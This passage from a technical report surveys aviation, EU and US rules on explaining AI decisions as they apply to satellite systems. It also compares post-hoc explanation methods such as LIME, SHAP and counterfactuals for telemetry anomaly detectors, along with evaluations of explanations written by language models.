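| 3A | AI acts independently, but a person can override it | Enough to override it when necessary | An onboard planner that alerts the ground to problems |
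| 3B | AI acts with no user involved | Nothing | An attitude controller between ground contacts |

An anomaly detector that only highlights odd telemetry looks like 1A, which would call for no special explanation. But 1B fits better if an operator relies on the alarm to choose a response, because that choice requires knowing the cause.

EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every level from 1 to 3, including 3B, however little explanation the user needs during operation.

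EASA considers an explanation relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. It might include the goal of the decision, the factors behind it and the source of the data. How much detail it should give depends on the user's expertise, the time available and how much the user already trusts the system. A novice may need more than an expert, and anyone in a hurry needs less because reading takes attention away from the task. During a 12-minute pass, a satellite operator might want only the name of the suspect wheel and the two conflicting readings, while an engineer studying the same fault the next day could use much more.

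EASA does not assume that an explanation should make people trust the system. If it reveals a malfunction, trust ought to fall.

The right time for an explanation also depends on the situation. If an AI system is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. People trained in how a system works can often interpret its behaviour without a message, which EASA calls latent explainability.

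When a satellite is out of contact, nobody on the ground can receive an explanation as the model acts. People can study LeLaR's decisions only before or after a turn. EASA also asks that the system record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, which is especially useful in this case. LeLaR has 39 inputs and three outputs each second, so the data for a 90-second turn, stored as 32-bit numbers, would take up about 15 kilobytes. That record would let engineers replay the turn, but it would not by itself explain the commands.

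EASA also wants a system to indicate the level of confidence in its output and to check that its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for. For example, ordinary software can warn an operator that a battery is colder than any in the training data. The operator then knows why the output may be unreliable, though not how the model reached it.

The guidance is weakest on whether an explanation is true. Issue 02 has a one-sentence objective that companies should ensure an explanation is valid. EASA describes at length how a company might comply on relevance, detail and timing, but offers no method for validity. An explanation could therefore be clear, brief and on time but misstate what produced the output. Such an explanation would lack what researchers call faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did.

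Proposed Issue 03 also addresses the problem of systems that nobody is watching. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight in the proposed issue. A person may supervise from a distance and intervene only after an alert, or an independent system may take over the human supervisor's work. InnoCube's 20-degree monitor resembles a very simple version of such a system, and it works without any explanation of the network.

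EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The rules would cover aviation, not satellites.

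In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) applied the same idea of proportion to AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. Satellite operators could use the same reasoning for a planning model if separate software checked every schedule in full before the satellite carried it out.

### Would a satellite detector be high-risk under the AI Act?

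The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main transparency and human oversight duties, in Articles 13 and 14, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. Many satellites, however, have both military and civilian customers. A detector that a defence ministry uses only on its own military satellites is outside the Act, but the exclusion doesn't apply if a company uses the same detector on a satellite whose images it sells to an army and to farmers. Article 2 also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which may cover an experiment like LeLaR.

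The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This critical infrastructure entry does not include space. A separate EU directive on the resilience of critical organisations does treat space as a critical sector, so an operator's ground stations could be critical under the directive even if none of its AI is high-risk under Annex III.

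Communications satellites are the main complication. Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, defines critical digital infrastructure by the directive's list for that sector, which includes providers of public electronic communications networks. A company that provides public broadband by satellite could therefore fall within the entry.

Its detector would also have to be a safety component, a term EU lawmakers clarified in 2026. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. AI used solely for convenience or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm contrasts AI that saves energy in a factory with AI that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down. A fault detector that puts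 a satellite into a safe state when its battery overheats is close to the shutdown example, while a model that only schedules downloads more efficiently is closer to the energy saver.

Intrusion detectors are easier to classify. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not themselves create rules, but this one makes it hard to argue that an ordinary intrusion detector is high-risk under the infrastructure entry. The exclusion might not cover a detector that searches telemetry for both faults and attacks, because cybersecurity would not be its only purpose.

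Article 6 makes another exception for systems listed in Annex III, which are not high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The provider must document why it thinks the exception applies. A detector that marks telemetry for an operator to examine has a better claim to this exception than one that shuts equipment down by itself.

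AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices. None of these laws is specifically about spacecraft, so a satellite's detector is unlikely to be high-risk on this basis.

Most satellite fault detectors, and nearly all pure intrusion detectors, therefore appear to fall outside the high-risk category. A fault detector that acts automatically on a satellite providing public communications is the most likely to fall within it. Regulators could still read the text differently, especially on whether losing an uncrewed satellite is the kind of harm the infrastructure entry is meant to prevent.

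### What a high-risk detector would have to explain

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026 delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product laws.

Article 13 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to make its operation transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output.

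Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. The article refers to the interpretation tools available but does not prescribe any. A provider could try to comply with a readable model, or with an opaque one supported by good documentation and post-hoc explanations. Neither article sets a minimum standard for how faithful explanations must be to the model.

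A stop function is harder to provide on a satellite, because an operator can't promptly stop a model that malfunctions between ground-station passes. A provider would probably need an onboard monitor as well as a command from the ground.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it does not cover the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III. A broadband customer who lost service because a detector shut down a satellite could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

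Technical standards should eventually supply more detail on transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has formally listed these standards, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. DLA Piper also notes that if an operator builds a high-risk detector around another company's model, their contract must give the operator the information and technical access it needs to comply. Without such terms, the operator may be unable to obtain an explanation that only the supplier can produce.

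Companies that provide or use AI within the scope of the Act must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, even if their systems are not high-risk. The 2026 amendments make clear that they need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge for each person. For a satellite operator, this could involve training control-room staff in what an anomaly score means and when the detector tends to fail, but the duty does not require an explanation with each alarm.

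### The draft EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed a separate EU Space Act in June 2025, with common rules on safety in orbit, resilience and environmental sustainability. It was still a draft in May 2026, so it imposed no duty to explain automated decisions. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* summarises a progress report from the Council of the EU. Member governments thought a simplified text was moving in the right direction, but they had not settled its scope, the treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, the division of responsibilities between authorities, or the rules for operators from outside the EU. All of them had also kept a formal reservation while they examined the text.

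The dispute over dual-use satellites could also matter for AI. If the Space Act's exemption differs from the AI Act's, a satellite with both civilian and military customers could fall under one law but not the other.

### US civil and military policy

US policy relies more on voluntary guidance and on rules for the government's own use of AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, includes "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In NIST's usage, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means in the context of the system's purpose.

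Federal agencies have firmer obligations under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on things such as rights, safety or high-value government property. A model that steers an expensive NASA satellite could therefore qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, and train operators to interpret their output. The memorandum excludes national security systems. It doesn't require a separate explanation for every output, so an agency could use an opaque model if it met the other conditions.

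The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for military AI in 2020. One of them, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This principle mainly concerns how people develop and operate a system, not tracing in the sense that flight-software engineers use the term.

The 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about what operators should see. It requires an autonomous weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not govern a network that only points an unarmed satellite, like the one the Air Force Research Laboratory flew in 2026.

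None of these US documents alone requires a private satellite company to explain its models to a regulator, but a government customer could put similar demands in a contract.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Systems covered | What must be explained to whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECSS *Machine learning handbook*, 2024 | Advice, unless a contract adopts it | Machine learning in European space projects, except software in criticality category A | No fixed duty; engineers should favour explainable models where the application benefits |
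| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 and Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance | Civil aviation | Model behaviour to engineers, authorities and investigators; relevant outputs to users, depending on the AI's authority |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Civil aviation | Nothing yet; it would adapt the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for product-related ones | High-risk AI, excluding exclusively military or national-security uses; few satellite detectors | How to interpret outputs, to organisations using the system; its abilities and limits, to human overseers |
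| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | AI within the scope of the Act, whether or not it is high-risk | No individual outputs; organisations must support AI literacy among staff |
| EU Space Act | Draft as of May 2026 | Space activities, with the exact scope in dispute | Nothing yet |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Voluntary | AI in general | No fixed duty |
| US memorandum M-25-21, 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | High-impact civil AI, excluding national security systems | How to interpret outputs, to the people operating the system |
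| US Defense Department AI principles, 2020 | Department policy | Military AI | Technology, development and operating methods, to relevant personnel |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding within the department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | System status and controls, to trained operators |

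## Explaining telemetry alarms after the fact

Suppose one of a satellite's reaction wheels starts to draw too much current. An anomaly detector on the ground scores each stretch of telemetry from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (very unusual) and sounds an alarm above 0.4. The score rises to 0.9, but the alarm doesn't include a reason. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to provide one.

Some detectors' scores can help identify the channels behind an alarm. An autoencoder's score combines its errors in reconstructing each channel, so software can list the channels with the largest errors. But Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, point out that a healthy channel can also have a large error if it normally varies with the faulty one. If a wheel's temperature usually follows its current, the autoencoder may use the abnormal current to reconstruct the temperature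 and get the temperature wrong too.

Listing the measurements with the largest errors can be nearly useless for locating a fault. For *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) collected 215 recordings from clusters of storage servers, each with 171 measurements. During many of the recordings, engineers deliberately cut off disks, isolated servers or killed software processes, so they knew which measurements each failure directly affected. For three detectors that were good at noticing failures, ranking the measurements by their share of the anomaly score was hardly better than random at identifying the affected ones. The study did not use satellite data, but satellites also produce many related measurements, of which only a few may point to the fault.

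### A simple model around one alarm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one particular input. LIME therefore builds a small surrogate model that imitates the detector near the alarm, and the engineer reads the surrogate instead. It works like this:

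1. Software makes many altered copies of the telemetry that caused the alarm, for instance by adding random noise to some of the values.
2. It runs each copy through the detector and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores, with one coefficient per channel, and selects the few channels that matter most.
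5. It fits the formula again with only those channels and shows their coefficients to the user.

If *f*(*z*) is the detector's score for a copy *z* and *g*(*z*) is the surrogate's estimate, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²)

*D* is the copy's distance from the original, and the user chooses the width σ. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

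LIME can correctly explain individual outputs of the invented alarm network with two hidden units, which measures the mismatch between a wheel's speed and its motor current. When speed is 0.9 and current is 0.2, the network outputs 0.7, and for all nearby inputs its output is exactly speed minus current. LIME would therefore find a coefficient of 1 for speed and −1 for current, from which the engineer could correctly conclude that more current would lower the alarm output. If the two values were exchanged, LIME would find the opposite signs, which would also be correct.

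Suppose an engineer wants to know why the network raises no alarm when speed and current are both 0.5. Moving either value in either direction raises the output, but a linear formula cannot represent this minimum. If the altered copies are spread evenly around the original, the best linear formula has coefficients of zero, which wrongly suggests that neither channel matters. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may not be faithful where the model is strongly curved. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user that figure alongside the explanation.

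The random copies also introduce error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one reason LIME explanations are uncertain, and two runs on the same alarm can produce different coefficients. LIME can be slow, too. In 2016, it took less than three seconds to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop, but about ten minutes for a large image network. Hardware has improved since, but a ten-minute wait would use up most of a 12-minute satellite pass.

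LIME can still reveal mistakes that don't show up in a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated online messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages with that word were in the atheism group.

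### Dividing the score between channels

LIME's coefficients describe how the score would change near the alarm. An operator may prefer to know how much each channel added to the score. The Shapley value, a game theory method suited to this kind of question, divides a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses it as the basis for an explanation framework called SHAP.

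For telemetry, the players are the channels and the winnings are the rise in the anomaly score. The software treats a channel as absent by replacing its real value with a normal one. In the wheel example, it needs four scores.

| Channels with their real values | Anomaly score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Wheel current alone | 0.5 |
| Temperature alone | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The current's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over the two possible orders. If its real value goes in first, it adds 0.4, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.5. If it goes in after the temperature, it adds 0.7, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.9. The average is 0.55. The temperature adds 0.1 if it goes in first and 0.4 if it goes in second, which averages 0.25. The two contributions sum to 0.8, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

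With *n* channels, the general formula for the contribution of channel *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other channels, |*S*| is the number of channels in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those channels have their real values. The first bracket is the share of all channel orders in which exactly the channels in *S* come before channel *i*. The second is how much channel *i* changes the score when added to *S*. With two channels, both shares are one half.

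The formula guarantees that the contributions add up to the whole rise in the score. Two channels that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a channel that never changes the score gets zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one explanation that adds up in this way has a certain set of desirable properties.

Even with these guarantees, the numbers are not easy to interpret. Alone, current raises the score by 0.4 and temperature by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.8. The formula splits the extra 0.3 equally, giving 0.55 for current and 0.25 for temperature. An operator who sees only these two values cannot tell that the detector reacted partly to a high current *at this temperature*. Some versions of SHAP can calculate such interactions separately.

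Each added channel also doubles the number of sets. Twenty channels require about a million scores, and 100 would require about 10³⁰, so software usually estimates the result from a sample. Takeishi and Kawahara, for example, used a standard setting that would sample 2,248 sets for 100 channels.

### The choice of normal values

A detector usually can't run with a channel missing, so someone has to choose a normal value, or baseline, to replace it. This choice can change the explanation for the same detector and alarm.

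Suppose the alarm happened in sunlight, when the wheel was warm. The scores in the table used each channel's average over the whole orbit as the baseline, which includes the cold of eclipse. An engineer might instead use averages from earlier sunlit periods, making the baseline temperature almost the same as the real one. Putting in the real current alone might then give a score of 0.8, while putting in the real temperature alone would leave it at 0.1. If the other two scores stay at 0.1 and 0.9, the current's contribution is now 0.75 and the temperature's is 0.05.

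Both calculations are correct. The first compares the alarm with an average moment in the orbit, and the second with other sunlit moments. An operator who sees the first may spend time investigating the temperature, so an explanation should include its baseline.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019), an early application of SHAP to autoencoders, relied on a small set of background data. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) proposes choosing background samples that resemble the anomaly's context. For a satellite, this could mean comparing sunlit periods with other sunlit periods.

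Takeishi and Kawahara measure how suspicious a group of channels is without using a fixed baseline. Their method holds the group at its real values and moves all the other channels to nearby values that make the anomaly score as low as possible. If the score stays high, the group must be unusual by itself. Finding the lowest score for every group would take too long, so the method solves the problem for one channel at a time and averages the results. They consider it practical for about 100 to 500 channels, far fewer than the 80,000 parameters the GRACE Follow-On satellites send.

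### Channels that move together

Related channels also make explanations harder to trust. Suppose two sensors measure the same wheel current, and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when either or both read high. Whichever sensor is added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.4 when averaged over both orders. The current still accounts for the full 0.8 rise, but the operator sees two moderate entries, and a less important channel could rank above both.

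To get these numbers, the software also had to run the detector on telemetry in which one sensor read high and its twin read normal. Working sensors would hardly ever produce such data, so the detector's training gives no reason to trust its score there. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, found the same fault in LIME and SHAP. Their models summarised each signal by statistics such as percentiles, and randomly changing those statistics could put a signal's 75th percentile below its median, which is impossible.

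Sometimes a fault disturbs many channels, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would be long. The European weather-satellite operator EUMETSAT has seen this on Sentinel-3, which carries a temperature-measuring instrument with infrared detectors cooled to below 80 kelvin. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when the cooling stops. Anomaly detectors pick up odd temperatures across the whole spacecraft. Heaters respond to those temperatures, which changes more readings. The reaction wheels may also change speed, because gas escaping from the warming instrument pushes on the satellite. All of these detections are accurate, but together they can make it hard to find the one that matters.

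EUMETSAT's remedy uses engineers' knowledge instead of an explanation method. In its tools, some parameters are "influencers" and others are their "followers". If an influencer is abnormal, the software does not evaluate its followers, so the operator sees far fewer alerts. However, a second, unrelated fault in a follower could go unnoticed while the first one lasts.

### Swapping in normal signals until the alarm clears

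Ates and colleagues developed CoMTE, a counterfactual method, to give operators shorter explanations and avoid using random data. It finds a small set of signals that would have changed the model's decision if they had been normal.

The software searches the training data for normal recordings similar to the one that caused the alarm. It takes one and tries replacing each signal in the alarm recording, one at a time, with the whole matching signal from the normal recording. It keeps the replacement that most increases the model's estimated probability that the data are normal, then repeats this with the remaining signals until that probability reaches 95%. It runs the same search with several normal recordings and returns the best result, penalizing explanations that need more than three signals.

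In the wheel example, a normal temperature signal would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.5, using the values in the first Shapley table, and the alarm would continue. A normal current signal alone would lower it to 0.2 and clear the alarm. The operator would see the real current plotted against the normal one. Temperature would not appear, although its Shapley contribution was 0.25, because the method stops as soon as the alarm clears.

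Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard. Taking the best single replacement each time is a shortcut that can miss a smaller set. Ates and colleagues also have a faster version that starts from random sets of replacements and improves them step by step.

They tested the method mainly on telemetry from supercomputers. For one program with a memory leak, their explanation contained two signals, while SHAP's contained 187 features with very similar scores. Most of their explanations had fewer than three signals, though difficult cases needed up to ten. On average, an explanation for one misclassified recording also corrected more than 40% of similar misclassifications.

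To test faithfulness, they trained models simple enough that they knew exactly which five to nine measurements each one used. The counterfactuals and SHAP listed only measurements that the models used, but on two of the four datasets LIME sometimes listed measurements that had no effect on the model. This is good evidence about the methods on simple models, but weaker evidence about deep networks, for which nobody has a list of correct answers.

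Ates and colleagues applied their method to one autoencoder, which had missed a network fault. It would have raised the alarm only if six related measurements of network traffic had all been higher, which suggests it had learned that they rise and fall together. An engineer could use this to see how strong a fault must be before the autoencoder detects it.

Even when every signal comes from a real recording, the combination may be unrealistic. If the software pairs last month's wheel current with today's wheel speed, for example, it may create a combination that the satellite could never produce. A change that clears the alarm also may not fix the fault. If a worn bearing raised the current, commanding a lower current would not repair the bearing.

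### What appears on the operator's screen

The European Space Agency has combined LIME and CoMTE in an explanation service for telemetry alarms, which Kotowski and colleagues presented in May 2025. A user or another program sends the service the suspicious telemetry, the name of the detector, the level of detail required and context such as the mission. The service runs the detector on altered telemetry and returns an interactive web page and a data file for other software. Since neither method needs access to the detector's weights, the service can work with any detector that has the right interface.

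Spacecraft operations managers get a short account of the anomaly and its cause so they can decide quickly. Operations engineers can also see a ranked list of the affected telemetry parameters and plots comparing the anomalous signals with normal ones. AI engineers can use the explanations to investigate false alarms and improve the detector.

For the wheel alarm, an engineer would probably see wheel current at the top of the list, with the real and normal currents plotted together. The manager's version needs more caution, because LIME and CoMTE show which signals affected the detector, and on Sentinel-3 many of those signals were far from the cause. Takeishi and Kawahara note that, strictly, locating a fault requires a physical or causal model of the system, which neither method has.

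The agency's team tested the service on CATS, a public dataset of controlled anomalies, with a detector called DC-VAE, a variational autoencoder developed for mobile-network data. Spacecraft operations engineers reviewed the results, and expert users helped design the reports in workshops. This is useful evidence that the reports suit their intended readers. But the team published no figures on how often the explanations identified the right parameter, how faithful they were to DC-VAE, or whether engineers made better decisions with them.

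Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that few explanation methods work with every kind of model and that the methods are still immature. AI was so little used in space operations that the team struggled to find real examples and had to construct realistic scenarios. The service only adds information for human operators. By May 2025 it had run in the operations centre's computing environment, and work to connect it to the centre's AI platform was under way. The project also built a tool that compares a forecasting model's explanations before and after retraining, which might expose tampered training data.

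The project also produced a catalogue of explanation methods for space, covering tables, images, text and time series such as telemetry. For each kind of data, it describes attributions, sensitivity analysis (which measures how the output responds to changes in the input), counterfactuals and interpretable models, with separate advice for users, developers and researchers. Anyone can read the *Graphical Introduction to eXplainable AI Techniques for Space Applications* (2025), but the full catalogue is available only to registered users from the agency's member states. The team plans to use the catalogue to update the ECSS *Machine learning handbook*, which could then give European projects more specific advice.

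### Tests against known faults

Earlier work on spacecraft had concentrated on the detector. In *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry*, Cuéllar, Santos and colleagues (2024) studied known anomalies in two sets of real NASA telemetry and designed features that captured differences in magnitude, frequency and waveform. They trained a model on those features and tested it on unseen data. It found every anomaly, and 95.3% of its alarms were correct. Its F0.5 score, which combines the two figures and gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, was 96.2%.

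Afterwards they analysed why the model had flagged particular data, and concluded that their features worked well. Features like these make explanations easier to read, because "unusual frequency" means more to an engineer than a hidden unit's value. But the 95.3% and 100% scores measure the detector's performance, not whether the explanations were right. The features also came from known types of anomaly, so the results are less informative about new ones.

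Narayan and Martin, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, call that use of explanation methods "cursory" and test LIME and SHAP against faults with known causes. They simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels. In each run, one wheel or one axis of thrusters lost some or all of its strength. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect the fault using 15 simulated flights, then tested it on a new one. Whenever it raised a correct alarm, LIME and SHAP ranked the telemetry channels by importance. They checked whether the faulty part's channels ranked near the top, using 1,000 test flights for each of three scenarios.

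| Scenario | LIME: relevant channel ranked first | SHAP: relevant channel ranked first | LIME: in the top three | SHAP: in the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning to a target attitude | 45% | 41% | Not given | Not given |
| Approaching another spacecraft, same starting conditions each time | 36% | 49% | 73% | 82% |
| The same approach, varied starting conditions | 27% | 32% | 60% | 64% |

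Narayan and Martin describe the quality of the explanations as generally high. The top-three figures support this better than the other figures do. In the turning scenario, the telemetry has at most six channels, two of which belong to the faulty wheel. If either counts as correct, a random guess would be right at least a third of the time, so 45% and 41% are unimpressive.

Both methods did worse when faults were subtle, when there were more channels, and when the random forest performed poorly. In the approach with varied starting conditions, the forest's F1 score was 0.48 in easy cases and 0.23 in hard ones. When the forest performs this poorly, an explanation that points to the wrong channel may still be faithful, because the forest may have mistakenly relied on that channel. Narayan and Martin suggest that SHAP is the more faithful method because its results rise and fall with the forest's.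 That is plausible, but their test compared the explanations with the actual fault, not with what the forest did.

The test also used one simple kind of model, while many telemetry detectors are neural networks, which Narayan and Martin recommend trying next. In other research, *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) reads the internal activations of a reaction-wheel detector instead of relying on inputs and outputs alone.

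### Explanations written by language models

A ranked list of channels still leaves the operator to work out what is wrong. A language model could write "Wheel 2 shows signs of bearing friction; see the procedure for reducing its speed." This sentence can succeed or fail in three separate ways:

- **The diagnosis** is correct if the bearing really is causing friction. It is merely plausible if an expert would find it believable.
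- **The source** is sound if the procedure exists and supports the advice.
- **The account of the detector** is faithful if the signs of friction are what raised the anomaly score.

Suppose the bearing is worn and the procedure is real, but the detector reacted to a short gap in the data. The operator would still do the right thing this time. But an explanation that cited the bearing would badly mislead an engineer deciding whether to trust the detector, because the detector might miss the next worn bearing if there were no gap. Operators therefore mainly need a correct diagnosis, while engineers qualifying a detector need to know what it reacted to.

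In August 2026, *Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations* introduced COMET, an advisory agent for universities and other small operators. Its detector is an autoencoder built from LSTM units, which keep a memory of earlier readings. When the detector flags a stretch of telemetry, a language model searches the mission's documents, procedures and past records and uses them to explain the event. In a public benchmark of simulated telemetry, the detector found most of the deliberately added anomalies. The language model's explanations could be traced to the telemetry and documents they were based on.

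Traceability lets an operator check the sources, which is an advantage over unsupported text. It doesn't establish that the diagnosis is right, and it is even weaker evidence of why the autoencoder's error was high. A language model that reads a manual and some telemetry can reach a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to that error. The reported results cover detection and traceability, so whether COMET's explanations are faithful to its own detector remains an open question.

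*TGTV* (2026), a paper on drone telemetry, criticises earlier systems that passed a detector's output straight to a language model and let it reason freely. It argues that without numerical evidence or traceable citations, the model's explanations can stray far from the data.

The agency's project has a different tool for text, which summarises mission reports and answers questions about them. For each point in a summary, it highlights the three passages that most influenced the language model and scores them from 0 to 1. One of its methods uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on different parts of the text. Another removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Unlike ordinary citations, the scores are meant to measure what the model used.

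An example from Kotowski and colleagues shows why the user still has to judge the highlighted passages. Asked about Earth, the model gives its place as third from the Sun, mentions its magnetic field and adds that scientists know of no life on other planets. The first two highlighted passages support this. The third, with a score of 0.40, is about how much of the surface is water, which the answer never mentions. The passage may have influenced the model, or the score may be wrong, and a reader can't tell which. The tool is also slow, and it explains a summary of documents, not a telemetry alarm.

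Language models did poorly at diagnosis itself in the storage-server tests. Stanzione and colleagues gave five models the recordings as images, statistics or written descriptions, with a single request each time. On average, the models named an affected measurement correctly in 1% to 2% of cases, and the best model did so in 4%. Most of the models reported an anomaly in every recording. Telling them that an anomaly was present improved their accuracy in naming a measurement by about 7 percentage points. These were general-purpose models without tools or special training, so an agent like COMET, which has a separate detector, might do better.

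Tests on aerospace data support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) introduced a benchmark of nine tasks. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for self-repairing satellites, the models performed reasonably well on single signals but failed on telemetry with many channels, and letting them look up extra information did not help. *PHOENIX* concludes that training on a mission's own kind of data is the only reliable solution. However, its design depends on such training, and the benchmark result alone doesn't rule out other solutions.

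Results are better on narrower problems. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tested language models on an underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. GPT-5.5 put the true cause among its top three diagnoses in 85% to 90% of trials, depending on the prompt. It ranked the true cause first in 75% of trials with one prompt but only 43% with another. Smaller models that could run locally did worse, and the best ranked it first in 20% to 30% of trials.

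Larger organisations are also building such tools. The Aerospace Corporation and Google have a proof-of-concept agent that combines telemetry, payload and ground-station data to help engineers investigate anomalies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*. Operators remain responsible for judging its recommendations. The article describes the agent's intended use but gives no test results.

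| Work | What the researchers tested | What the test measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ates and colleagues | Whether explanations listed only measurements that simple models used | Faithfulness |
| Cuéllar and colleagues | How many anomalies the detector found, and how many alarms were correct | Detector performance |
| Narayan and Martin | Whether channels of the faulty part ranked highly | Correct diagnosis |
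| Kotowski and colleagues, telemetry service | Operations engineers' opinion of the reports | Plausibility and usefulness |
| Stanzione and colleagues | Whether detectors' scores and language models identified known failures | Correct diagnosis |
| *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* | Whether language models ranked the true cause highly | Correct diagnosis |
| *Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations* | Detection of known anomalies, and links from explanations to documents and telemetry | Detector performance and cited sources |

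Only Ates and colleagues measured faithfulness directly, and they did so on models simple enough to read. But engineers can roughly check faithfulness on any detector. If a language model attributes an alarm to the wheel's current, they can replace the current with a normal signal and run the detector again. If the detector's score fell from 0.9 to 0.2, that would support the explanation. If it stayed at 0.9, the wheel might still be faulty, but its current probably didn't set off the alarm.

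## Fault detectors whose inner workings can be read

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals explain a detector by changing its inputs and observing how its score changes. Engineers can also study its inner workings by building it from quantities they already understand, working out how a satellite's channels influence one another, or examining the numbers a neural network computes before it produces a score.

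### ATHMoS: alarms from ordinary statistics

ATHMoS, the detector at the German Space Operations Center, has been in routine use since 2022. According to the conference poster *ATHMoS*, by Helmsauer, Del Moro and Schlag, the detector started with more than 1,000 parameters from the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, and by December 2025 it also covered GRACE Follow-On.

The software described in *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer, 2023) cuts a year of telemetry for each parameter into 90-minute windows, each about the duration of one low Earth orbit. A new window starts every 30 minutes. The software then reduces each window to a short list of statistics. For a temperature or a voltage, these include the quartiles, the average of the smoothed signal and the spread of the noise that smoothing removed. For an on/off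 flag, they include how often the value changes.

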